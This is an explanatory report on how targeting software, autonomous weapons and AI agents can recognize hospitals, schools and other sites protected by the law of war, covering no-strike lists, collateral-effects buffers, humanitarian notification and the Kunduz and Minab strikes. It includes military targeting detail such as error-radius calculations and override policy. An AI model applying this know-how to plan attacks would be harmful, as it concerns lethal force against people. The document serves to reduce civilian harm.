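# Teaching autonomous systems to recognize and respect protected persons and sites

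## What the law protects and how a machine can be told

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, limits what the parties to an armed conflict may attack. It protects hospitals, ambulances, medics, aid workers, wounded and surrendering soldiers, schools and cultural sites, each under certain conditions. Soldiers have always had to recognize these people and places to spare them. Armed forces now give part of that work to software: programs that search imagery and intercepted signals for targets, weapons that pick their own targets once launched, and AI agents that operate inside computer networks. To tell a hospital from a barracks, such a system can check a register, read a sign such as the red cross, or infer what a place is from how it looks and what happens there.

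### Protected persons and sites

Most of the relevant rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, which governs international armed conflicts. The main classes it protects are:

- medical units, vehicles and staff (Articles 8, 12, 15 and 21), where "units" includes hospitals, blood transfusion centers and medical depots, fixed or mobile;
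- relief workers, the subject of Article 71, who as civilians also have the general protection of Article 51;
- the wounded and sick (Article 10), and anyone *hors de combat*, or out of the fight: in enemy hands, clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or too badly hurt to put up a defense (Article 41);
- civilian objects (Article 52), meaning every object that is not a military objective, and so normally schools and homes;
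- historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage (Article 53).

There are separate rules for civil defense workers, for dams and nuclear power stations, and for aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

Some of the definitions depend on facts that a sensor cannot easily detect. People count as wounded or sick only if they need medical care and refrain from any hostile act. Gillard (2026) notes in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* that the condition need not reach any minimum severity. Medical facilities have the special protection of Article 12 only if they belong to a party to the conflict or have its authorization, which is largely a matter of paperwork. A civilian clinic without that paperwork is still a civilian object, so a machine that cannot check the paperwork can still decide correctly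 whether to fire.

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. It therefore does not bind Iran, Israel or the United States, the three main parties to the 2026 war, as a treaty. But much of its text is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, treats the definition of a military objective in Article 52 and the precautions in Article 57 as customary law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind all three states, already contain the core rules on hospitals.

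### What an emblem does

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal help a belligerent to identify medical facilities, vehicles and staff. The protection comes from the law itself, so an unmarked hospital is as protected as a marked one, and Gillard stresses that nobody has to display the emblems. Article 12 of Additional Protocol I invites the parties to tell each other where their medical units are, but a missing notification exempts no one from the duty to spare them. Under Article 56, dams and nuclear power stations likewise keep their protection without the three orange circles that can mark them.

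Unmarked medical sites are common enough to matter. Armies sometimes leave the emblem off to avoid revealing a camouflaged frontline unit. In some recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organizations have left it off because they feared it drew fire. Gillard cites the Danish contingent in Afghanistan, which, after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff, recommended that medical personnel not display the emblem.

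Article 18 requires each party to try to make its own medical units identifiable and to try to adopt methods for recognizing units that use the emblem. Software that detects emblems is one way to meet the second requirement.

### Doubt and the duty to verify

When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 likewise requires the attacker, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is not contributing to military action.

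It is debatable how much doubt triggers the presumption. Many states attached declarations on how they read the treaty, which the Dutch government collects in its Treaty Database under *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. In its declaration, the United Kingdom applies the presumption about persons only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and denies that the presumption overrides the commander's duty to protect the troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, addresses doubt in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The ICRC's position is that doubt calls for an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", which it considers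 especially demanding for objects normally in civilian use. Neither reading sets a numerical threshold, but software that estimates probabilities needs one, so somebody has to decide how likely it must be that a building is a school before the system refrains from attacking.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. If it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target, the attack must be "cancelled or suspended".

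The duty depends heavily on what counts as "feasible." The British and Canadian declarations both define it as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, counting military as well as humanitarian considerations. States differ slightly on what a commander ought to have known. Under Austria's declaration, the test is the information "actually available" when the commander decided. Under Belgium's, it is the relevant information that was available and that the commander could feasibly have obtained. If a targeting program never checks a hospital register kept by another office in the same headquarters, an officer who relied on the program might have an excuse under the Austrian wording but would have a much weaker one under the Belgian. Just Security argues that the duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data on the target.

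The United Kingdom also limits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. If the designers of a weapon that chooses its own targets provide no way to call it back, then on the British reading there may be no one with that duty once the weapon is in the air. The ICRC wants a new treaty that would close this gap by requiring effective human supervision, timely intervention and a means of deactivation.

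### How protection ends

Under Article 13, a hospital loses its special protection only if someone uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian function, such as storing weapons or sheltering able-bodied fighters, and a warning from the other side then goes unheeded. The warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Gillard notes that some military manuals waive the warning when troops are responding to fire from the building, although the treaties contain no such exception.

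Even then the hospital keeps the status of an ordinary civilian object, which an attacker may strike only if its use makes it a military objective. Gillard gives the example of fighters who run cables from a hospital's electricity supply into tunnels underneath. This is harmful to the enemy, but it probably does not make the relevant part of the hospital a military objective. When a hospital's use does meet the test, usually only the rooms involved become a military objective, and the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to patients and staff against the military advantage.

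Article 13 also lists things that do not count as harmful: light weapons staff carry for self-defense, sentries at the door, rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, and soldiers there for medical reasons. These features would show up on camera, and a classifier trained to associate armed men with military sites would tend to treat a guarded hospital as a base.

The warning raises a different difficulty because no sensor can detect whether anyone has sent one. Loss of protection also depends on how the recipients responded. A system that decides on its own that a hospital has lost its protection has skipped that step, unless a person has entered the warning and its outcome. In practice there may be little to enter, since Gillard found it extremely difficult to find recent cases of warnings. No warnings were reported before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen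 or Myanmar, and the public Israeli warnings about facilities in Gaza did not identify the alleged acts clearly enough.

The rules are looser for the other classes. Civilians lose protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A school loses protection when its use makes it a military objective, and the attacker then has only the general duty to warn civilians of an attack, where circumstances permit. A soldier who is out of the fight becomes a lawful target again by committing a hostile act or trying to escape.

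### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for the people who decide whether to strike. It might search a week of satellite images and list the buildings that look like weapons depots. The people deciding can catch a mistake before the strike if they have time to review the system's output and something to check it against.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. According to the ICRC, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It does not need to use AI, and a land mine fits the definition. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Unless an operator is watching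 and can intervene, any ability to recognize protected status must therefore be built in before activation. Most current autonomous weapons are fairly safe in this respect, because militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. To keep it that way, the ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. This would remove much of the need for a weapon to recognize a medic or a school.

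The third kind, an AI agent, is a program that pursues a task on computers by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. In a military operation it might search an opponent's network for a way to disable a command post. It sees file names, login pages and machine addresses, with no red cross on a roof to identify a hospital. The treaty applies less clearly to this case. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence", which may not include wiping a hospital's patient records. But Article 12 requires the parties to respect and protect medical units as well as not attack them, and shutting down an intensive care unit's computers seems incompatible with respecting it.

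The legal duties stay with people in all three cases. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report wide agreement among states and legal experts that the law addresses humans, not machines. States also seem to agree that commanders may use autonomous functions to help carry out their duties, but not on how far commanders may rely on them. In this sense, recognition software is part of how a commander verifies a target, so any error it makes is an error in that verification.

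### Lists, emblems and judgment

In list-based recognition, software compares the coordinates of a proposed strike with a no-strike list, a military's register of places that its forces may not attack, before anyone approves the strike. It can detect that the coordinates fall inside a hospital's grounds only if the list entry covers those grounds. Many medical organizations share their coordinates with the warring parties, and Gillard reports that they have learned from experience to give the entire perimeter rather than a single central point.

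Emblem-based recognition identifies protected people and objects by a sign they display. For example, a drone's camera detects the red cross on the roof of an ambulance, and the drone leaves the vehicle alone. Unlike a list entry, an emblem moves with the thing it marks, but it has to be visible, and the attacker has to trust that it is genuine.

In judgment-based recognition, the system infers protected status from appearance, activity and context. For example, a camera shows a soldier who has dropped his rifle and lies motionless, and the software classifies him as wounded. He wears no emblem and could not have been listed in advance. The same is true of an improvised clinic in a basement. Whether software can make such judgments well enough is disputed, but no other method of recognition works in these cases.

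A list entry or an emblem is a good reason to hold back, but the absence of both does not make an attack lawful, since protection does not depend on either. Article 41 similarly protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, whether or not the attacker noticed. A program that treats every unlisted, unmarked object as a lawful target is therefore wrongly designed, however accurate its list is.

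### Missed detections and false alarms

A recognition system can make two kinds of error. It can fail to recognize that a person or site is protected (a missed detection), or it can treat a lawful target as protected (a false alarm).

Gillard gives a realistic example of the first. After a battle, many wounded fighters arrive at a hospital with their phones. The opponent has been tracking those phones and sees a cluster of signals in one building. The readings are accurate, but the opponent may wrongly conclude that a communications unit has moved in.

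A system can have high overall accuracy and still miss every protected site. If it examines 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are protected, and labels them all lawful targets, it is right 98 percent of the time. The useful figure is the share of protected sites it misses, and calculating that requires knowing which sites were protected.

Making a system more cautious usually means that it misses fewer protected persons and sites but raises more false alarms. The presumption of civilian status tends to favor accepting that trade-off. False alarms can still do harm, because a gun position that the system mistakes for a clinic goes on firing. This concern is behind the British declaration about protecting troops. Operators who see too many false alarms may also stop paying attention to correct ones.

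### What a machine can do about it

A machine can respect a protected site in three ways. It can refuse to act, so that a decision-support system does not propose a listed hospital as a target and a weapon does not fire at it. It can pause, which allows time for another look and matches the duty in Article 57 to suspend an attack when the target turns out to be protected. Or it can refer the case to a person, along with the information that raised the doubt.

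Which of these is realistic depends on the system. Referral suits decision-support software, where a person is already due to review the output. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot refer the decision to anyone, so it needs a safe default, such as breaking off. An agent on a network can usually stop and refer the decision with little disruption, provided that it detects that it is inside a hospital and that stopping does not leave something broken. The duty also extends beyond holding fire at the hospital, because a strike on a lawful target next door can still kill patients, and the people planning it have to take those deaths into account.

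All of this helps only an attacker who wants to comply. Better recognition can prevent unintended strikes, but it won't stop a commander who means to hit a hospital, and that commander could use an accurate list of hospitals to choose targets. Gillard recounts an incident from November 2023 in Ethiopia's North Gonder Zone, where government forces were already using a hospital as a base. When a wounded fighter arrived, they stopped the doctors from treating him and executed him, even though they knew that he was wounded and that they were in a hospital.

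## Building and maintaining a list of places not to attack

A no-strike list can protect a hospital only if the hospital is on it, the entry is still correct, and the people and programs choosing targets check it. Much of the American procedure is public. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, covers the list and the method for estimating harm to whatever lies near a target. Joint Publication 3-60 (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a targeting manual, explains where the list fits into target selection. Just Security describes the 2015 instruction as the former source of the estimation method, so some details may have changed.

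American forces keep the no-strike list separate from their target lists and from the restricted target list. The restricted target list holds lawful targets that need special handling, such as an enemy cell phone tower that American troops also use. The commander responsible for a region approves the no-strike list and should appoint a single coordinator to manage it.

### Creating an entry

An entry starts with a nomination. Intelligence agencies, other government departments, allied forces and outside organizations can report a site, and the Joint Chiefs expect some reports to arrive by phone, fax or email. A full nomination gives the site's name, its coordinates and how accurate they are, its perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when.

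An analyst then confirms what the site is. Many of the errors to look for are clerical: coordinates that mark the center of a city instead of the building, one hospital under two names, or a name attached to another site's identification number. Checking takes time, so if a site is at risk in the meantime, a command may list it before anyone has verified it. The command accepts a possible false alarm to avoid a missed detection.

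The location of a site on the list has to be as accurate as that of a target. Analysts record the center of the site and the corner points of its boundary, using the best imagery they have. The Joint Chiefs rank the possible sources, with a database of stereo images at the top. They consider satellite images with a resolution of 5 or 10 meters too coarse for automated tools.

The analyst also assigns a code for the site's function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 77612 for a mosque. The codes fall into two categories:

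- Category I, the more sensitive, includes medical facilities, schools, religious and cultural sites, embassies, the premises of aid organizations, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals.
- Category II includes housing, markets, stadiums, power and water utilities, police and fire stations, and food stores.

A site's code largely determines whether it is on the list. To draft a list for a new country, staff search the military's central database of facilities for a core set of codes, then add to the results. If a school's record has a military code, as happened in Minab, the search will miss it, however accurate its coordinates are. The core set also leaves out most of Category II, including apartment buildings, so a building's absence from the draft is very weak evidence that no one lives there.

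The best-known successful no-strike list comes from NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya. Archaeologists and heritage organizations compiled the coordinates of important cultural sites and gave them to military planners, who added them to the list. At Ras Almargeb, government forces had parked radar vehicles beside a Roman fort. An air strike destroyed the vehicles, and heritage specialists who visited that autumn found only minor damage to the fort.

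This is encouraging, although nobody can know where the bombs would have fallen without the list. Cultural sites are also the easiest to list. Roman ruins, for example, do not move or change function, and specialists already know where they are. A list of clinics is harder to compile and goes out of date much sooner.

### Checking a target against the list

Software can check a proposed target against the list with simple geometry. It first tests whether the aimpoint, the spot the weapon should hit, lies inside the outline of any listed place. If not, it measures the distance from the target to the nearest outline and compares it with how far the weapon's effects extend.

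The American term for this reach is the collateral effects radius. It combines the distance at which the warhead can do serious harm with an allowance for error. The error has two parts: the weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the aimpoint's coordinates may be slightly wrong. The Joint Chiefs express each as the radius of a circle that contains 90 percent of cases, and combine them as follows:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

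A delivery error of 6 meters and a location error of 8 meters combine to give an error of 10 meters. If the warhead is dangerous out to 150 meters, the full radius is 160 meters. A proposed target lies 200 meters from the center of a hospital, but the hospital's grounds extend 60 meters toward it. The grounds are therefore 140 meters from the target, which is within the radius. A program that stored the hospital as a single point would measure 200 meters and find no conflict.

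American planners usually draw this buffer around the target, but a program can instead draw it around each entry on the list, since the distance between the two is the same. The Joint Chiefs allow the second method for moving targets. Planners mark the buffer around each building along a vehicle's expected route, and a strike needs further analysis if the vehicle is inside one of these areas.

If the target itself is on the list, the command normally has to remove the entry before anyone may attack. If a protected site is only within the buffer, planners move to a more detailed estimate. The first of the five levels of estimate uses a single radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. Later levels account for the particular weapon, its fuse and the surrounding buildings. At the fifth level, planners estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or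 injure, and a commander may still approve the strike after weighing those casualties against the military advantage.

Even a result of "low" leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the military sets the radius so that an unprotected person beyond it has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The estimate also leaves out passing cars and pedestrians that nobody could predict.

NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) likewise called for "particular care" with targets near an entry on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph because it derives the duty to minimize incidental harm from proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian losses, rather than from the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. Software should therefore issue a warning and require a decision when a listed site is inside the buffer, and stop the attack when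 the site is at the aimpoint.

Because the list may be incomplete, the Joint Chiefs tell analysts to search recent imagery for protected sites missing from it, especially those in Category I. They also note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. Looking up the coordinates of the intended building cannot prevent such an incident if the crew is aiming at a different one.

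### Getting the list to the crew

After approving the list, the regional commander must send it to subordinate and supporting commands, which pass it down to every level. The main channel is the central database, but units without access can receive the list by email or from a website. Planning systems can display it as a layer on a map. Before any attack, someone must check the target against the latest version of the list.

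This step failed on October 3, 2015, when an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also known as Doctors Without Borders. Dawn's *Staff fleeing Kunduz hospital shot in US airstrike, says MSF report* reproduces MSF's account that it had emailed the hospital's coordinates again to the US Department of Defense and Afghan ministries in the preceding days, as the fighting intensified. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, later summarized the military's own investigation. Its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the coordinates were correct and in the no-strike database. However, the aircrew did not have ready access to the database.

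The list could have reached the crew at several points. Planners left it out of their concept of operations for retaking Kunduz. The Washington Times (2016) quotes the official report's finding that the list was "available but not considered", and adds that the plan was loaded into the aircraft's computers without it. One officer in an operations center remembered seeing a piece of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the strike. On the night of the strike, the crew took off 69 minutes early, and PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* attributes the missing data to this short notice. Then a communications system failed on the way to Kunduz. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the aircraft could no longer receive updates from several headquarters or send them information.

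The crew was looking for a Taliban-controlled building about 400 meters from the hospital. The hospital roughly matched the description they had, and they opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF began calling American officials at about 2:19. The message passed through several levels of command before the officer on the ground realized what the gunship was hitting and stopped the attack at about 2:38. The military's investigation counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

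The two investigations relied on different evidence. MSF used debriefings with its staff, emails, phone records, and photographs from before and after the attack. The American team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including the aircrew, and had full access to classified information. MSF could document that it had sent the coordinates, but only the military could find out what happened to them afterward. Both investigations concluded that the United States had the correct location. Their agreement is strong evidence, because the military had little reason to concede the point if it was untrue.

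It is less clear that an ordinary list check would have prevented the attack. The crew meant to hit a different building, not the hospital, so checking that building's coordinates would probably have found no match. To catch the error, software would have had to look up the guns' actual aim point before the crew fired. The same applies to a drone or any other weapon that selects its target late. Software that checks the target only when planners approve the mission, and not after the weapon has settled on an object, will miss this kind of mistake.

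CENTCOM (2016) lists the changes that followed. Staff verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan, and more than 9,000 personnel received extra training on the rules for using force. Aircraft systems now carry the no-strike database from takeoff, so they depend less on the radio. MSF also received contact details for the American command center in Afghanistan, because the attack had continued for 19 minutes after MSF first called.

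A weapon's copy of the list can be out of date, so the weapon could query a central database in flight instead. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as part of a larger system in which the weapon detects a signal from a building, locates its source and checks the database for a protected facility registered there. The paper acknowledges that the weapon may be unable to send the query, and suggests leaving unclear cases to a person.

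But a radio failure can cut the weapon off from both the database and the person, as partly happened over Kunduz. It seems safer for the weapon to carry a date-stamped copy of the database and update it whenever it has a connection. The software must also distinguish between finding no match and having no list. If a program treats a missing file as an empty list, it will approve every target, and the screen may show no sign of the error.

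### Keeping entries current

Even a well-built list goes out of date as schools close, clinics move and armies take over warehouses. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries, 2 percent of the sites change use each year, and staff review each entry every five years, spreading the work evenly. At any moment, the average entry was last reviewed two and a half years ago, so about 5 percent of the entries (2 percent × 2.5), or 500 sites, are wrong. As long as the share of wrong entries is small, it is roughly the yearly rate of change multiplied by half the interval between reviews.

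The following table shows how this share depends on the two numbers. It assumes that a changed entry stays wrong until its next review.

| Sites that change use each year | Time between reviews | Entries that are wrong | Reviews needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 years | about 5% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 1 year | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 20% | 5 years | about 40% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 6 months | about 5% | 20,000 |

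War can easily push the rate of change toward the lower rows, just when analysts have the least time for reviews. Some wrong entries are fairly harmless, such as a closed school that is still on the list. Such an entry is a false alarm if the building has become a lawful target. The calculation doesn't include sites that have become protected since the last search and have no entry. These are the missed detections, and reviewing existing entries will not find them.

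An organization's move causes both errors at once. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and Just Security mentions reports that they relied on an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that summer that the databases used to check the target still had the embassy at its old address. The planners did check for protected sites, but their records listed the building the embassy had left and omitted the one it occupied.

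American rules limit the age of imagery used to estimate collateral damage but set no interval for reviewing each entry on the no-strike list. Commands should not strike on the basis of an estimate whose imagery is more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this limit is not a standard for refreshing the database, and they call for frequent and routine reviews of the list. Recent imagery may still reveal an outdated entry near a target if the analyst recognizes the building's current use.

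To find new sites for the list, analysts start with the areas around existing targets. If there are no target lists or designated search areas, they work through populated places by importance, starting with the national capital and leaving those with fewer than 20,000 people until last. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but village clinics are likely to be missing from the list when a war spreads to areas that nobody had expected to bomb.

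Crews and analysts can also find new sites for the list while searching for targets. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure for targets that appear during an operation, when they find that an object is not a target, they can discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. Entering it is more useful because the next crew will not have to make the same judgment.

### Retiring an entry

Removing a site from the list is slower than adding one. If a school becomes a weapons store, staff keep the original school record and create a second record with a military code. The regional commander, or someone the commander has designated, must then approve the change, and the command must record the date, time and reason. The site may move to a target list only after these steps are complete.

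American policy allows forces to attack a listed site before anyone updates the lists if the strike is time-sensitive and intelligence has confirmed the site's military use, or if troops are under fire from the site. A program that blocks attacks on every listed site would therefore be stricter than the policy, and commanders would probably demand a way to override it. The override could at least require a name and a reason, to leave a record.

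The second record can also become outdated. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original function within 12 months, the Joint Chiefs recommend removing the protected record and leaving only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed site under review. If they do not, and the fighters leave in the fourteenth month and pupils return, the database will list the school only as a target until it has gone through nomination again.

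### Humanitarian notification

Aid organizations have their own way to report locations, called humanitarian notification. An organization sends the coordinates and a description of a site or planned journey to a coordinator, usually the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which passes them to the warring parties. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) explains that people used to call this "deconfliction" and that aid workers now generally avoid the word because of its military connotations.

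Humanitarian notification systems vary from war to war. OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* describes the Ukrainian system, which dates from 2015 and has an online portal with separate templates for fixed sites and overland missions. For Iraq and Syria, an OCHA guide describes a voluntary system that began in September 2014 by sending fixed locations to planners in the US-led coalition, and later added journeys.

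A notification does not automatically put a site on a no-strike list. In a 2024 paper for the research institute Chatham House, Gillard explains that well-equipped armed forces tend to reassess each site and compare the notification with their own intelligence. These forces also need a central office to receive notifications and pass them to the units that plan and carry out attacks. Gillard cites the 2024 Israeli strike on a World Central Kitchen convoy as an example of what can happen when the information does not reach those units.

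Gillard also warns against notifying too many places. The system for Gaza has long covered only sites that a humanitarian partner runs and is confident are exclusively humanitarian. In Yemen, the list grew to more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories, and there were even temporary notifications for restaurants and supermarkets that UN staff visited. Aid organizations cannot vouch for places they do not control, and Gillard doubts that any military can make real use of tens of thousands of additional entries.

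Software weakens the second objection, since a program can compare a target with 28,000 points almost instantly, but it does not help with the first, because people still have to confirm that each entry is correct. UN officials and some militaries have reasons to let the list grow anyway. The officials fear blame if they remove a site and someone then bombs it, and the militaries cite the number of notified sites as proof of how careful they are.

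Removing a site from the list is also difficult. If an armed group takes over an aid warehouse, the organization will not want to keep notifying it as humanitarian. But deleting it immediately would reveal to the other side that something had changed, which is military intelligence and could compromise the organization's neutrality. Gillard describes a practical solution in which the coordinator updates the whole list at regular intervals and gives no reasons for individual deletions. Between updates, however, the list can include sites that the organization knows no longer belong on it. Software should not treat a deletion as evidence of military use, because the organization may have just closed an office.

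Notification depends on the good faith of the party that receives it. Global Observatory's *Improving "Notification" Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019) gives the example of an MSF facility in Yemen that the Saudi-led coalition bombed in June 2018, despite having received its coordinates every week for more than two months. In 2022, after the coalition hit a detention facility in Yemen, its officials argued that nobody had notified them of the site. The lack of notice is no defense, because protection does not depend on notification.

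The most troubling case is Syria, where the UN started a notification system in 2014 that included hospitals. The Syrian government never joined, but Russia did, and OCHA assumed that the Russians passed the information to Syrian forces. Hospitals that had shared their coordinates were still bombed. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry into attacks on notified and UN-supported sites in the northwest. In a summary the UN published in April 2020, the board found it highly probable that the Syrian government, its allies or both had carried out several of the attacks, but it did not specify which allies. Russia left the notification system later that year.

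These attacks alone do not show whether the attackers ignored the coordinates, failed to pass them to pilots or used them to find the hospitals. In any of these cases, aid organizations took a risk by sharing their locations and received no reliable protection in return. Some medical organizations stayed out of the Syrian system because they feared the attackers would use the list to choose targets. Elsewhere, the operators of some clinics supported by MSF have refused to let it share their locations for the same reason.

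### Strengths and gaps

A list has advantages over other ways of recognizing a protected site. It works at night and through cloud, and it needs no sensor that can pick out a small symbol on a roof. In Kunduz, the crew attacked in darkness, and investigators found no internationally recognized medical symbol that was readily visible from the aircraft. Checking the actual aimpoint against a list would still have identified the site as protected.

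Lists are also easy to audit. An investigator can find out whether an entry existed, who changed it and which version the software used. This let the Kunduz investigation rule out a wrong entry and trace the failure to the later steps. It is much harder to reconstruct why an image classifier mistook a hospital for a barracks.

Most of what the list misses either moves or has only just appeared. An ambulance on an unplanned journey has no useful coordinates to register, and neither does a medic on foot. Organizations can notify the warring parties of a convoy's route in advance, but in some countries the parties have turned this into a permit system by treating a notification as ineffective until they acknowledge it. Gillard notes that the UN's own security rules have sometimes made this worse by requiring acknowledgment before staff may travel. A new clinic will be missing from the list until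 somebody reports it and somebody else enters it.

Lists are also less effective with armed groups, which may lose contact with aid organizations when fighting is heaviest and have less use for GPS coordinates if they have no aircraft. MSF therefore also marks its buildings with an emblem or its own logo. Recipients of a list also can't assume that every entry is honest, since a party to the conflict could try to register a military site as a clinic.

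The American list can also include computer networks, identified by internet addresses and, where possible, by the location of the machines. In 2015, staff had to enter these by hand because the procedures were not yet mature. The buffer is harder to define for a network than for a physical site. The Joint Chiefs note that a thousand miles of physical distance may matter less than the number of links to the next system, or how similar the two systems' code is. At the time, they had no joint method for estimating an attack's effects on other systems.

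## The Minab school strike: an outdated record in an AI-assisted process

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An American targeting database still listed it as military about ten years after it became a school. American forces were using AI software to manage their targets, and accounts differ on how much it contributed to the mistake.

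### The attack

That morning, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing, according to the news agency AP, which reconstructed the day from interviews, video and satellite images. Many families had not yet arrived when the missiles hit. Reported times for the strike range from about 10:45, according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), to about 11:16, according to an injured teacher.

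Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor lowered the Iranian toll from 168 to 156, of whom 120 were students. The two totals are close, and Airwars counted the prosecutor's names only where it found independent sources for them. So the toll is fairly well established, even though the Iranian government has used the victims in its propaganda.

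The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security cites photographs of fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile and a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs a munitions consultancy, told NPR (2026) that the United States was the only country in the conflict that used Tomahawks.

Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Just Security counts three. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first one hit. The injured teacher remembered less than a minute between the first two explosions. If that is right, there was no time to reassess between them, and any check on the building had to happen before the first missile hit.

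### What officials have said publicly

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has come closest, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. President Trump said in June that he did not think it was an American strike. In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike.

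The military seems to have understood the main facts quickly. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report, that the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. A general from outside Central Command then investigated and sent the command his findings in April. Cohen's sources complained that nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the Pentagon intended the outside investigation to replace that stage.

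Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the findings would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which retells another Bloomberg report. The Pentagon still had not released them on November 26, when Newsweek published O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

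Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. Several news organizations have reported the outdated label. They may share sources, but satellite images independently confirm that the building had changed use. No similar evidence is available to check claims about which warnings commanders saw or how far they relied on software. UN human rights officials have called for an independent investigation.

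### How the old label survived

In 2013 the school building and the naval base were in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that nearby watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in an intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. An official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets never learned of it.

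The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so a correction made in one of them reaches the targeting staff only if someone copies it into MIDB.

The DIA, which oversees MIDB, passed the building's military code to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites The New York Times. The missiles apparently hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was. In Kunduz, by contrast, the hospital's record was correct and the crew aimed at the wrong building.

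Old imagery does not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, about three years after the fence and entrances appeared and around the time the analyst recognized the school. Even these images probably contained enough evidence to question the military label, if someone had checked them for that purpose.

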